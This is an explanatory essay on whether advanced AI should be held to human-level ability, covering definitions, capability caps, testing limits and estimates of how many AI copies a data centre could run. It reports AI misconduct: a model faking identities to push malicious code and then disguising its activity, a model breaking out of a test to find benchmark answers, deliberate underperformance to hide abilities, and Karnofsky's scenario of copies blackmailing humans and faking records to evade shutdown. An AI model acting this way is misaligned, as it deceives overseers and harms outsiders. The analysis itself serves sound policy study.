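# Should advanced AI be limited to human-level ability, or allowed to exceed humanity?

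## What does it mean to keep AI at human level, and what are the alternatives?

A human-level limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule or design that keeps an AI's abilities at or below those of an individual human. AI systems learn to perform tasks from data or experience, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer, and they have overtaken people in more and more kinds of thinking. The alternatives to a limit let intelligence grow past its present human level, but differ over whose intelligence grows. It could grow only in enhanced humans, who raise their own intelligence through biology, brain implants or emulation (a computer simulation of a particular brain), so that the more intelligent beings are still those people or their descendants. It could also grow in separate agents, which are AIs that pursue goals by their own decisions, are neither people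 nor extensions of people, and come to shape human affairs because they are more capable than humanity.

Under a human-level limit, a large hospital might use an AI that reads scans and drafts treatment plans about as well as an average doctor or an expert one, depending on where the limit is set. A human colleague could check its work and do its job if necessary. If humans were enhanced instead, the best diagnoses would come from a doctor whose implant lets her hold ten thousand case histories in mind at once, and the patient would still be dealing with a person. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) illustrates the alternative of separate agents with one AI that analyses all the incoming patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, designs the treatments, manages the clinical trials and schedules the staff. It works at or above the level of the top specialists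 in each area, for several hospitals at once. Aguirre uses this example to describe AI that only matches or somewhat exceeds the best human experts. Dealing with an AI far beyond that would be less like talking to another mind and more like bargaining with a more advanced foreign civilization.

Calling such a system an agent does not imply that it has feelings or a conscience. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes moral agency, which depends on inner motives and intentions, from legal agency, the power to create or change rights and duties by acting. A corporation has legal agency without being a person in the ordinary sense. Whether a single AI could have legal agency is controversial, but an AI can make consequential decisions long before philosophers or courts settle the question.

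### Which human, at which task, at what speed?

There is no agreed definition of "human-level" AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy opens *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) with a technology company that unveils a new AI and invites you to try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that the AI is human-level, so it cannot do these things because most people cannot. The story is a joke, but it fairly describes what a strict limit would require. Engineers would have to take away the arithmetic and memory abilities that computers have almost automatically.

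Yampolskiy argues that human-level AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are not the same thing. In Yampolskiy's usage, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would show that humans are not general. Existing narrow systems, which do only one kind of task, provide possible examples. Some predict a person's age, gender and smoking status from an image of the retina, and others recover passwords from the sound of typing. Yampolskiy also borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose a surgeon cut the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from an eye to the brain and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. Even if the operation took place in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well as before, because its wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying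 neighbouring points of the image. A program that did not depend on this arrangement would learn equally well from the scrambled input.

An AGI confined to human subjects and human capacity is therefore a human-level AI, and the limit takes away some of what a broader kind of machine could do. Yampolskiy goes further and equates AGI with superintelligence, and the paper infers from this that the step from one to the other will be abrupt. That inference is weak, because the time engineers will need to get from a good machine to a much better one doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

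Other writers draw their lines elsewhere. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), uses three grades, and Aguirre uses four for general-purpose systems:

| Term | What the AI must match or exceed |
|---|---|
| AI (Chalmers) | An average human |
| Human-competitive AI (Aguirre) | An average human, across a broad range of tasks |
| Expert-competitive AI (Aguirre) | Human experts at most tasks, with limited autonomy |
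| AI+ (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Human experts at roughly all intellectual tasks, without help |
| AI++ or superintelligence (Chalmers) | The most intelligent human, by as much as that human exceeds a mouse |
| Superintelligence (Aguirre) | The combined expertise of humanity |
| AGI (Yampolskiy) | Any agent at all, in what it can learn |

The standards in these rows differ widely. A limit set at the average human would forbid an AI that practises law as well as a good lawyer, while one set just below Chalmers's AI+ would permit an AI as able as the cleverest person alive. Aguirre describes the human-competitive grade as the level of a typical professional in one part of his essay and as the level of an average human in another. No individual meets his standard for full AGI, the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts, because nobody is an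 expert at everything.

Which tasks a limit covers matters as much as which humans it uses for comparison. If the limit applies to each task separately, even a pocket calculator exceeds it at arithmetic. If it applies to an average across tasks, an AI could be far better than any human at designing computer viruses and still comply, provided it was poor enough at other things. Yampolskiy points out that superiority in a few strategic fields is enough to make an AI dangerous, even if it isn't general. A limit meant for safety therefore has to be defined by specific abilities rather than a single intelligence score.

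Definitions also differ on whether speed counts as intelligence. Chalmers stipulates that a faster mind, with nothing else changed, is no more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary of this debate, holds that speed alone can make a mind superintelligent. An AI that thinks exactly like an average office clerk but a hundred times faster would get through a year of thought in under four days. It would be at human level on Chalmers's definition but could be a superintelligence on Bostrom's.

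### The ways of exceeding a person

Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Reading Group* reproduces, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It comes in three forms, and *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter in which Bostrom sets them out, describes each:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
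- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on work that divides into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organizes them better.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, as people can do things that other animals cannot.

The forms perform differently even on ordinary tasks. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Companies and governments are collective intelligences of a sort, and their abilities can be uneven. A chain of shops is much better than any single employee at working out procedures to prevent theft, though this may take it months, and it reacts to a shoplifter no faster than the employee standing nearby.

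Bostrom says the forms differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks each can already do, but share the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. A very fast mind of ordinary quality, for example, could spend its extra time designing a better mind. This matters for a human-level limit because a rule that caps only the quality of an AI's thinking leaves developers free to run it faster or run more copies of it. There is a lot of room for more speed, because Bostrom estimates that digital components are ten million times as fast as neurons, and that signals travel between them about two million times as fast as signals in the brain. Component speed does not translate directly into speed of thought, so these figures are an upper limit for the hardware, not a prediction about any particular AI.

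Aguirre divides the subject differently, attributing an AI's ability to replace people to a combination of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person directing or checking it. Generality is breadth of scope and the capacity to adapt to new tasks. Intelligence, in this narrower sense, is competence at cognitive tasks. A top chess program has superhuman intelligence at chess but almost no generality. The chatbots of 2023 were general but had little autonomy, since they mostly waited for instructions and left any action to the user. A self-driving car has a fair amount of autonomy within a single job. Until recently only humans combined all three to a high degree, and Aguirre attributes both the value and the danger of AGI to that combination. The alternative Aguirre favours is Tool AI, which may be very capable but does not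 have high levels of all three.

An AI can also do each step of a job well and still fail at the job as a whole. Aguirre calculates that if a task takes twenty steps and each must go right, a worker who is 97% reliable at each step completes the task only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). People routinely complete such tasks, but in early 2025 these compounding errors were a main reason why AIs that scored at expert level on exams could not do an expert's work.

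### From Turing to Chalmers

People have worried about machines surpassing them since the early days of computing. In a May 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain, and that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than its makers. Even if people could keep it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing compared this to being superseded by the pig or the rat, but considered the machine a much closer prospect. If it came at all, he thought, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

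The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

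Retellings tend to omit that proviso, as Gizmodo notes, along with the first sentence of Good's paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good therefore supported exceeding humanity, subject to the proviso. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge rejected that condition in a 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In the terms used here, Vinge thought Good's machine would be a separate agent whether or not its builders wanted one.

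Chalmers considered what options people would have in a world that already contained AI beyond human level, and found four: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means that people have little or no contact with the more intelligent machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to find this unattractive, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Inferiority means that people share a world with machines that are superior to them. Chalmers doubts that this would work, because the machines would run so much faster, and thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. Integration means that people become superintelligent themselves, through brain enhancement or through emulation followed by enhancement. Chalmers prefers this option,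 though keeping pace with non-biological systems would probably require giving up the biological brain entirely in the long run.

Two of the options set out above are on this list. Integration corresponds to enhancing humans, and inferiority is, in Chalmers's view, what would result from creating separate agents. The human-level limit is missing because Chalmers asks about a time when greater minds already exist. It appears earlier in the paper, among what Chalmers calls defeaters, which stop intelligent beings from using their capacity to create greater intelligence. Besides disaster and lack of interest, these include active prevention, which corresponds to a limit because it involves deciding that the outcome would be bad and that the research must stop.

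### Where AI stands in December 2026

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise. Sixteen years later, AI surpasses the best humans in parts of mathematics. It has improved as quickly at sustained work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements by the research group METR in which AI systems went from completing 30-second tasks on their own in March 2023 to 15-minute tasks in February 2025. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI still has trouble with long chains of steps, but this no longer keeps it out of expert work.

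AI systems have become more autonomous as they have become more skilled, and not always in ways that developers wanted. Fourie recounts a cybersecurity test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, pursuing its assigned goal, researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. One test is weak evidence of how such models behave in general, but it does show that a current system can choose methods that affect outsiders and that nobody told it to use.

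In 2010, limiting AI to human level meant stopping research short of a distant goal. A limit in 2026 would mean holding back abilities that developers are about to add and, if it covers mathematics, removing some that people already use. A limit on overall ability, or on the combination of Aguirre's three properties, would restrict less, but whoever set it would have to decide how much superhuman skill to allow in individual fields.

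### Danger, desirability and prevention

People debating whether to limit AI to human level often conflate three questions: whether AI that exceeds humanity would be dangerous, whether it would be desirable if it were safe, and whether anyone can prevent it.

Much of the disagreement about the dangers of advanced AI is about facts. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine believe that people will lose control of it and die out or be permanently disempowered. These two groups expect much the same pace of progress but disagree about whether the builders can stay in control. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work, affecting jobs and the concentration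 of wealth, but they do not expect it to overturn civilization. Better evidence about control and the pace of progress could in principle change which doctrine people accept.

Such evidence would not settle whether a safe superhuman AI is desirable. Turing thought humanity would feel humbled even if it could switch the machines off, and Chalmers's objection to human inferiority applies even if the machines are devoted to human happiness. Good, by contrast, claimed that humanity needs a superhuman machine to survive. All three arguments concern what people would gain or lose if the machines stayed under control.

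Whether superhuman AI can be prevented depends on politics and engineering, not on whether it would be dangerous. Aguirre thinks prevention is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips that advanced AI depends on. Fourie reports a more sceptical view, that an effective worldwide moratorium on the most advanced research is unlikely. Aguirre's position shows why it helps to keep the questions separate. For now, Aguirre holds that superhuman AI would be dangerous, that most people do not want it, and that governments can stop it. But Aguirre leaves open the possibility that humanity will later deliberately choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

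## How could an AI's abilities be held to a human level?

Programmers have been making computers perform worse on purpose for decades. In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. A machine that never got a sum wrong would be easy to identify, so Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes. The chatbot Eugene Goostman later convinced a third of the judges in one such contest that it was human by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. Some video-game designers make a computer-controlled opponent miss its first shot to warn the player where the attack is coming from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose using the same approach to make AI safer. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers have deliberately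 limited it to match human ability, and they suggest limits that would keep a general AI at or below the level of an average person.

### Limits copied from the brain

Most of the proposed limits start from estimates of what a human brain can do:

| Limit | How it would work | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | At most 10 gigabytes (GB), and preferably far less | Permanent access to all human knowledge |
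| Working memory | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, because people can hold only about seven items in mind | Handling much more information at once than a person can |
| Processing delay | A tenth of a second to take in a complex image, and a longer pause for harder choices | Reacting and deciding faster than people |
| Operations per second | No more than the brain performs, which is at most about 10¹⁷ | Speed superintelligence |
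| Self-modification | A built-in rule against rewriting its own code, and encryption of that code | Escape from the other limits |
| Human biases | Errors of judgment that designers build in | Takeover plans, hacking and misbehaviour when nobody is watching |

The pause for harder choices follows Hick's law, a finding in psychology that the time people take to choose rises linearly with the entropy of the options. Entropy is higher when there are more options and when they are closer to equally likely. Eight equally likely options have three bits of entropy and two have one bit, so the artificial pause would be about three times as long for eight options as for two.

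The 10 GB storage limit is far below the brain's own capacity. A brain has around 5 × 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and if each stores one bit, the total is roughly 60,000 GB. Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose 10 GB so that an AI couldn't store the text of English Wikipedia, which takes up about 12 GB when compressed. They think an AI that carried a copy would be superintelligent in quality, because it would have direct access to all human knowledge. This overstates what an encyclopedia can do. People with phones have had the same access for years without becoming superintelligent, and an AI with an internet connection would have it too, even with very little storage.

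The most unusual part of the proposal is giving the AI human biases. An AI subject to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go better than they do, would fail at planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the habit of seeing only the usual use of an object, would stop it from hacking things. Status quo bias would make inaction attractive, and the spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave equally well without supervision. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn designers to add such biases cautiously, because they can also cause irrational behaviour.

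A more basic problem is that people have every bias on the list, and some people have still planned successful coups. Several of the biases could also do harm. An overoptimistic planner may attempt a takeover that a realistic one would reject as hopeless. Conservatism, which is meant to keep the AI's initial values in place, would preserve bad values as firmly as good ones.

### Where artificial stupidity fails

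Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that limiting an AI's operations per second is not enough to hold it to a human level. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and the brain may not perform them efficiently. An AI with better algorithms could do more than a person with fewer operations, so an AI limited to human speed could still be superintelligent in the quality of its thinking.

Their defence of the ban on self-modification is circular. They consider whether the AI might manipulate someone into changing its code, and reply that an AI of at most human intelligence wouldn't be persuasive enough. But they assume that the other limits have already worked. Even if those limits have worked, ordinary people talk others into breaking rules every day.

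The limit itself is also hard to define. Suppose engineers had a complete description of human cognitive limits, including which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers the person is likely to give. A machine could use that description to pass any version of Turing's test, so writing it is at least as hard as passing the test. According to the proposal, passing the test requires solving every problem that people can solve, so engineers would need something like human-level AI before they could say exactly what human level is. They can still limit particular quantities such as memory, as the proposal does. Current language models could help with the fuller description because they imitate human answers well, but some already exceed people in other respects.

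The authors admit other weaknesses in the design. It applies only to AI that uses neural networks to imitate the parts of a brain. Banning self-modification may be very difficult, and may conflict with corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it. An AI under such heavy constraints may not be capable of general intelligence. The design also can't serve as a first step towards a safe superintelligence, because it is safe only if the AI stays weak.

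Developers in 2026 could not apply these limits to their best models without replacing them. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its July 2026 model, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 GB, or 140 times the limit. Kimi K3's successor can keep a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in view at once, far more than a working memory of two or three pointers could hold. Yet 1,400 GB is only about 2% of the estimated storage of a brain. Kimi K3 would therefore be allowed under a storage limit matched to the brain but forbidden under the one that Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose, so storage is evidently a poor guide to ability.

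### Capping computation

Aguirre proposes limiting the computation used to make and run an AI, rather than limiting the parts of its mind. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. In Aguirre's example, nobody may use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training cap is meant to stop an AI from becoming too powerful, and the operating cap is meant to stop it from working too fast.

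Such a rule needs a way of counting computation that developers cannot easily evade. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the AI's output, including those used to prepare its data. If a small model learned from a large model's answers, its total includes the computation used to train the large model, so a developer cannot hide a huge training run by releasing only the small model. Computation used for trial models that people examined and discarded does not count. For a system running steadily, the operating rate is roughly the speed of the computers it runs on.

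These caps are far above human level, at least if the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the figure Trazzi and Yampolskiy take from Bostrom. The operating cap is a thousand times that rate. An AI that used computation as efficiently as a brain could think a thousand times as fast as a person, or its operator could run a thousand copies at normal speed. By age thirty, a person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so their brain has performed about 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the training cap. Both comparisons are rough, because a brain's operations are different from a computer's and 10¹⁷ is an upper estimate. The training comparison also leaves out the long evolution that shaped the brain.

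Aguirre's proposed caps on computation are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and Aguirre does not claim that they would hold AI at human level. Computation is a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk, and Aguirre expects only a very low cap would prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption. For AI near human level, the proposal relies on regulation and on strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

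### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

A cap on FLOP also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough for what once took about 16 times as much (2.5³ ≈ 15.6). Aguirre accepts that if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, a computation limit would not be useful for long.

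The estimates for language models are mostly higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate in a new way, from models' scores on many tests, and arrived at figures that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Over three years these differences become very large:

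| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Growth in what a fixed cap allows after three years | Training cap that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Aguirre's plan would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut the cap a hundredfold in a little over four years, to 10²⁵ FLOP. At that level, the plan initially requires developers only to register a training run. Aguirre also says the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls about 30% a year, so more organizations could afford to train up to the cap, and a regulator would have to watch more of them.

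The table may exaggerate the erosion, because it assumes that efficiency improves at the same pace whatever happens to computing budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both save more computation in larger training runs. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from computing budgets growing about fourfold a year, and a cap that stopped this growth would slow that part too.

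A cap on training computation would slow development even if it became less effective as algorithms improved. According to the safety report, the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, effective computation grows fifteenfold, and a cap would reduce that to threefold or less. This delay would be useful, but a rule that stays at human level would need a measure that still tracks ability as algorithms improve.

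### Measuring what the computation achieves

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a limit on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The limit would be set in log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower value is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Developers would agree on a value they will not go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient algorithm would not get around this limit, because log-perplexity measures the quality of the predictions regardless of how much computation produced them.

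The recent figures also suggest that estimates of efficiency from before 2026 may be out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A compute cap would have prevented some of this, since OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But AI is contributing to the design of OpenAI's newest models, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of improvements in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

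Perplexity would also be a flawed basis for a limit. Developers test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator thezvi points out that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's value would have allowed almost all of that progress. And no value corresponds to human level, because nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which point.

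### Removing one ability

A developer can try to leave out one particular ability instead of limiting all of an AI's abilities. Moonshot tried this with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) introduced in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later stage of learning by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

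It then tested versions with and without the filtering on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released, filtered version 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the 57-point gain that the unfiltered version made over Kimi K3.

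According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the absolute frontier of hacking ability, a more modest aim than a human-level limit. The result is still relevant to any attempt to remove one skill from a capable model. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as repairing one, so a model that learns to program well probably also learns a good deal about breaking programs, even from data that never mentions attacks.

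A filtered model can still be an excellent programmer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its filtered model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores don't show how much better the model might have been without the filtering.

Developers can also attempt unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses an ability. If the model's weights are open, other people can train it further too, and may be able to restore the ability. Aguirre observes that users generally strip the safeguards from open models. Leaving the relevant data out of training from the start should be harder to reverse than a refusal added at the end, because anyone who wants the ability back has to supply the missing knowledge.

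Holding down general ability while keeping many useful skills would be harder still. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, and fitted a simple equation to them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Although each model has only one capability number, the equation accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so a cap that lowered general capability would probably lower medical, legal and scientific skill too.

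This evidence is not conclusive, because the correlation partly reflects that developers have mostly been trying to improve everything at once. Even so, Anthropic's Claude models show some specialization, doing better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A developer who tried to build a model that was brilliant at diagnosis and mediocre at everything else might achieve more specialization than current models suggest is possible.

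### Could a test show that a limit has held?

A regulator might want a measure like the capability scale that Ho and colleagues devised, because it scores very different models on the same scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. But the zero point is the difficulty of one benchmark, and no score represents a person. The closest link to people is a formula that converts a model's score into the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. It gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Even this is weak evidence of whether a model is at human level, because a person who can do a three-hour task can usually also hold down a job for years.

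The result also depends on the choice of test. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking benchmark. When British and American government evaluators had it attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Both results put K3 well behind the leading models, but a regulator couldn't tell from either figure alone how a skilled human hacker would have done.

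A model can also score higher or lower than its real ability. Constantin recounts that in August 2026, Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online, which could have made it look more capable than it was. For a human-level limit, scores that are too low are the more serious problem. Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI realizes that people are observing it, hides its abilities, and reveals them only when it no longer feels threatened. Turing's machine would similarly get its sums wrong to pass as a person. A tester would get the same answers from an AI that cannot exceed human ability and one that is choosing not to.

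One proposed remedy is to log how much computing power the AI uses on each task, in records it cannot erase, and if possible without its knowing that it is monitored. The logs might help identify a model that uses a lot of computing power on a problem and then gives a poor answer. Hiding the monitoring is becoming less realistic, however. OpenAI expects that models with lower perplexity will recognize tests more often, and that today's main methods of checking alignment will work less well on them.

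A test can underestimate a model even if the model hides nothing. GPT-4 could already reason usefully by writing out intermediate steps, and this led OpenAI to develop the training methods behind its later reasoning models. A tester who found GPT-4 safely below some limit in 2023 would have been right about the product but wrong about what developers could soon get from a model that predicted text about equally well. Better tools, more time to think or further training can each raise a model's performance after the test. A test can therefore prove that a model exceeds a limit, but a low score proves only that the testers did not get it to do so. If someone later finds a way to make the model exceed the limit, the developer can withdraw access to a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

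## Would many human-level AIs together still outmatch humanity?

If a limit kept every AI at or below the ability of a human expert, a single copy running at human speed would be no more dangerous than an expert, and the world already has many millions of experts. But few developers would use an AI that way.

Each new surgeon takes about thirty years to raise and train, but a new copy of an AI needs only a chip to run on and starts with everything the first copy has learned. The researcher Carl Shulman compared this to Windows in an interview (*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*), saying that once the software exists, anyone can make as many copies as they like and pay only for more hardware. Copies can also share what they learn later. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that millions of copies pooling their experience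 at work could pick up missing skills very quickly.

An AI copy doesn't sleep, so it can work about 8,760 hours a year, compared with 1,840 for a person who works 230 eight-hour days. It may also think faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. But he acknowledges in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world may slow it down. For example, a biologist who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for cells to grow.

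### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could take over without being far cleverer than people, although most early warnings assumed it would be. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. It would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computation used to train it would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for one year. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

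The copies could increase their numbers by earning money to rent more computers and by working out how to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky thinks that if they coordinated against humanity, people would face something like a hostile planet of skilled workers connected to Earth by the internet.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the copies by switching the computers off. The copies could recruit or blackmail human allies, who would buy property and servers in their own names, or could fake the records of a company's servers so that they seemed to be doing their assigned work. A balance of power among rival companies and governments with their own AIs would also offer little protection if the AIs sided with one another.

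That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and leaves the reasons to later essays. Without that assumption, several hundred million copies are just a very large workforce. The essay still refutes the idea that limiting each AI's ability is enough to make AI safe, because it shows that the outcome would also depend on what the copies wanted.

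### How many copies fit in one data centre?

Karnofsky's figures were guesses about an AI of the 2030s, but current hardware and models allow a better estimate. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, can perform about 2 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second and draws up to 824 megawatts. The first of its eight buildings holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the whole site has the equivalent of about 400,000.

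Suppose the data centre runs only Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so each token takes 64 billion operations. The data centre could therefore process about 30 billion tokens per second. That would be enough to run 900 million copies at 35 tokens per second each, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable.

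No operator could get near this figure. A model has to read its input before it writes anything, and agents read far more than they write. Chips also lose time moving data in and out of memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allows for these delays, using 111 test runs of a nearly identical model, and estimates the output of the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips. Abilene's share would be:

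| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies running at once | Person-years of work in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary questions) | 2.4 billion | 67 million | 40–400 million |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 710 million | 20 million | 12–120 million |
| 128,000 (long coding session) | 59 million | 1.7 million | 1–10 million |

The last column relies on Epoch AI's observation that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and a 230-day working year takes up to 1.8 billion. Counting by speed of thought would give larger numbers. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, and by that measure the coding agents in the middle row would do 400 million person-years of work. The task-based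 estimate is better because AIs often need many more words than a person to do the same work.

A simpler calculation also gives a result in the millions. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, can do an hour of expert work in half an hour on tasks that models can already do. Abilene is equivalent to about a million H100s, so at that rate it could do roughly 10 million person-years of such work a year, compared with the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer.

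These figures apply only to tasks that such a model can do. An AI that matched experts at everything might be much larger. GPT-5 takes an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so Abilene could run between one-ninth and two-thirds as many copies of it. Estimates based on the brain vary even more. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations per second, the site could run 20 million copies, but at 10¹⁷, the upper estimate that Trazzi and Yampolskiy use for the brain, it could run only 20,000.

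Even 20 million copies would be far fewer than the world's billion or so knowledge workers. But Abilene was only the third-largest AI data centre in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest would grow 35-fold in three years.

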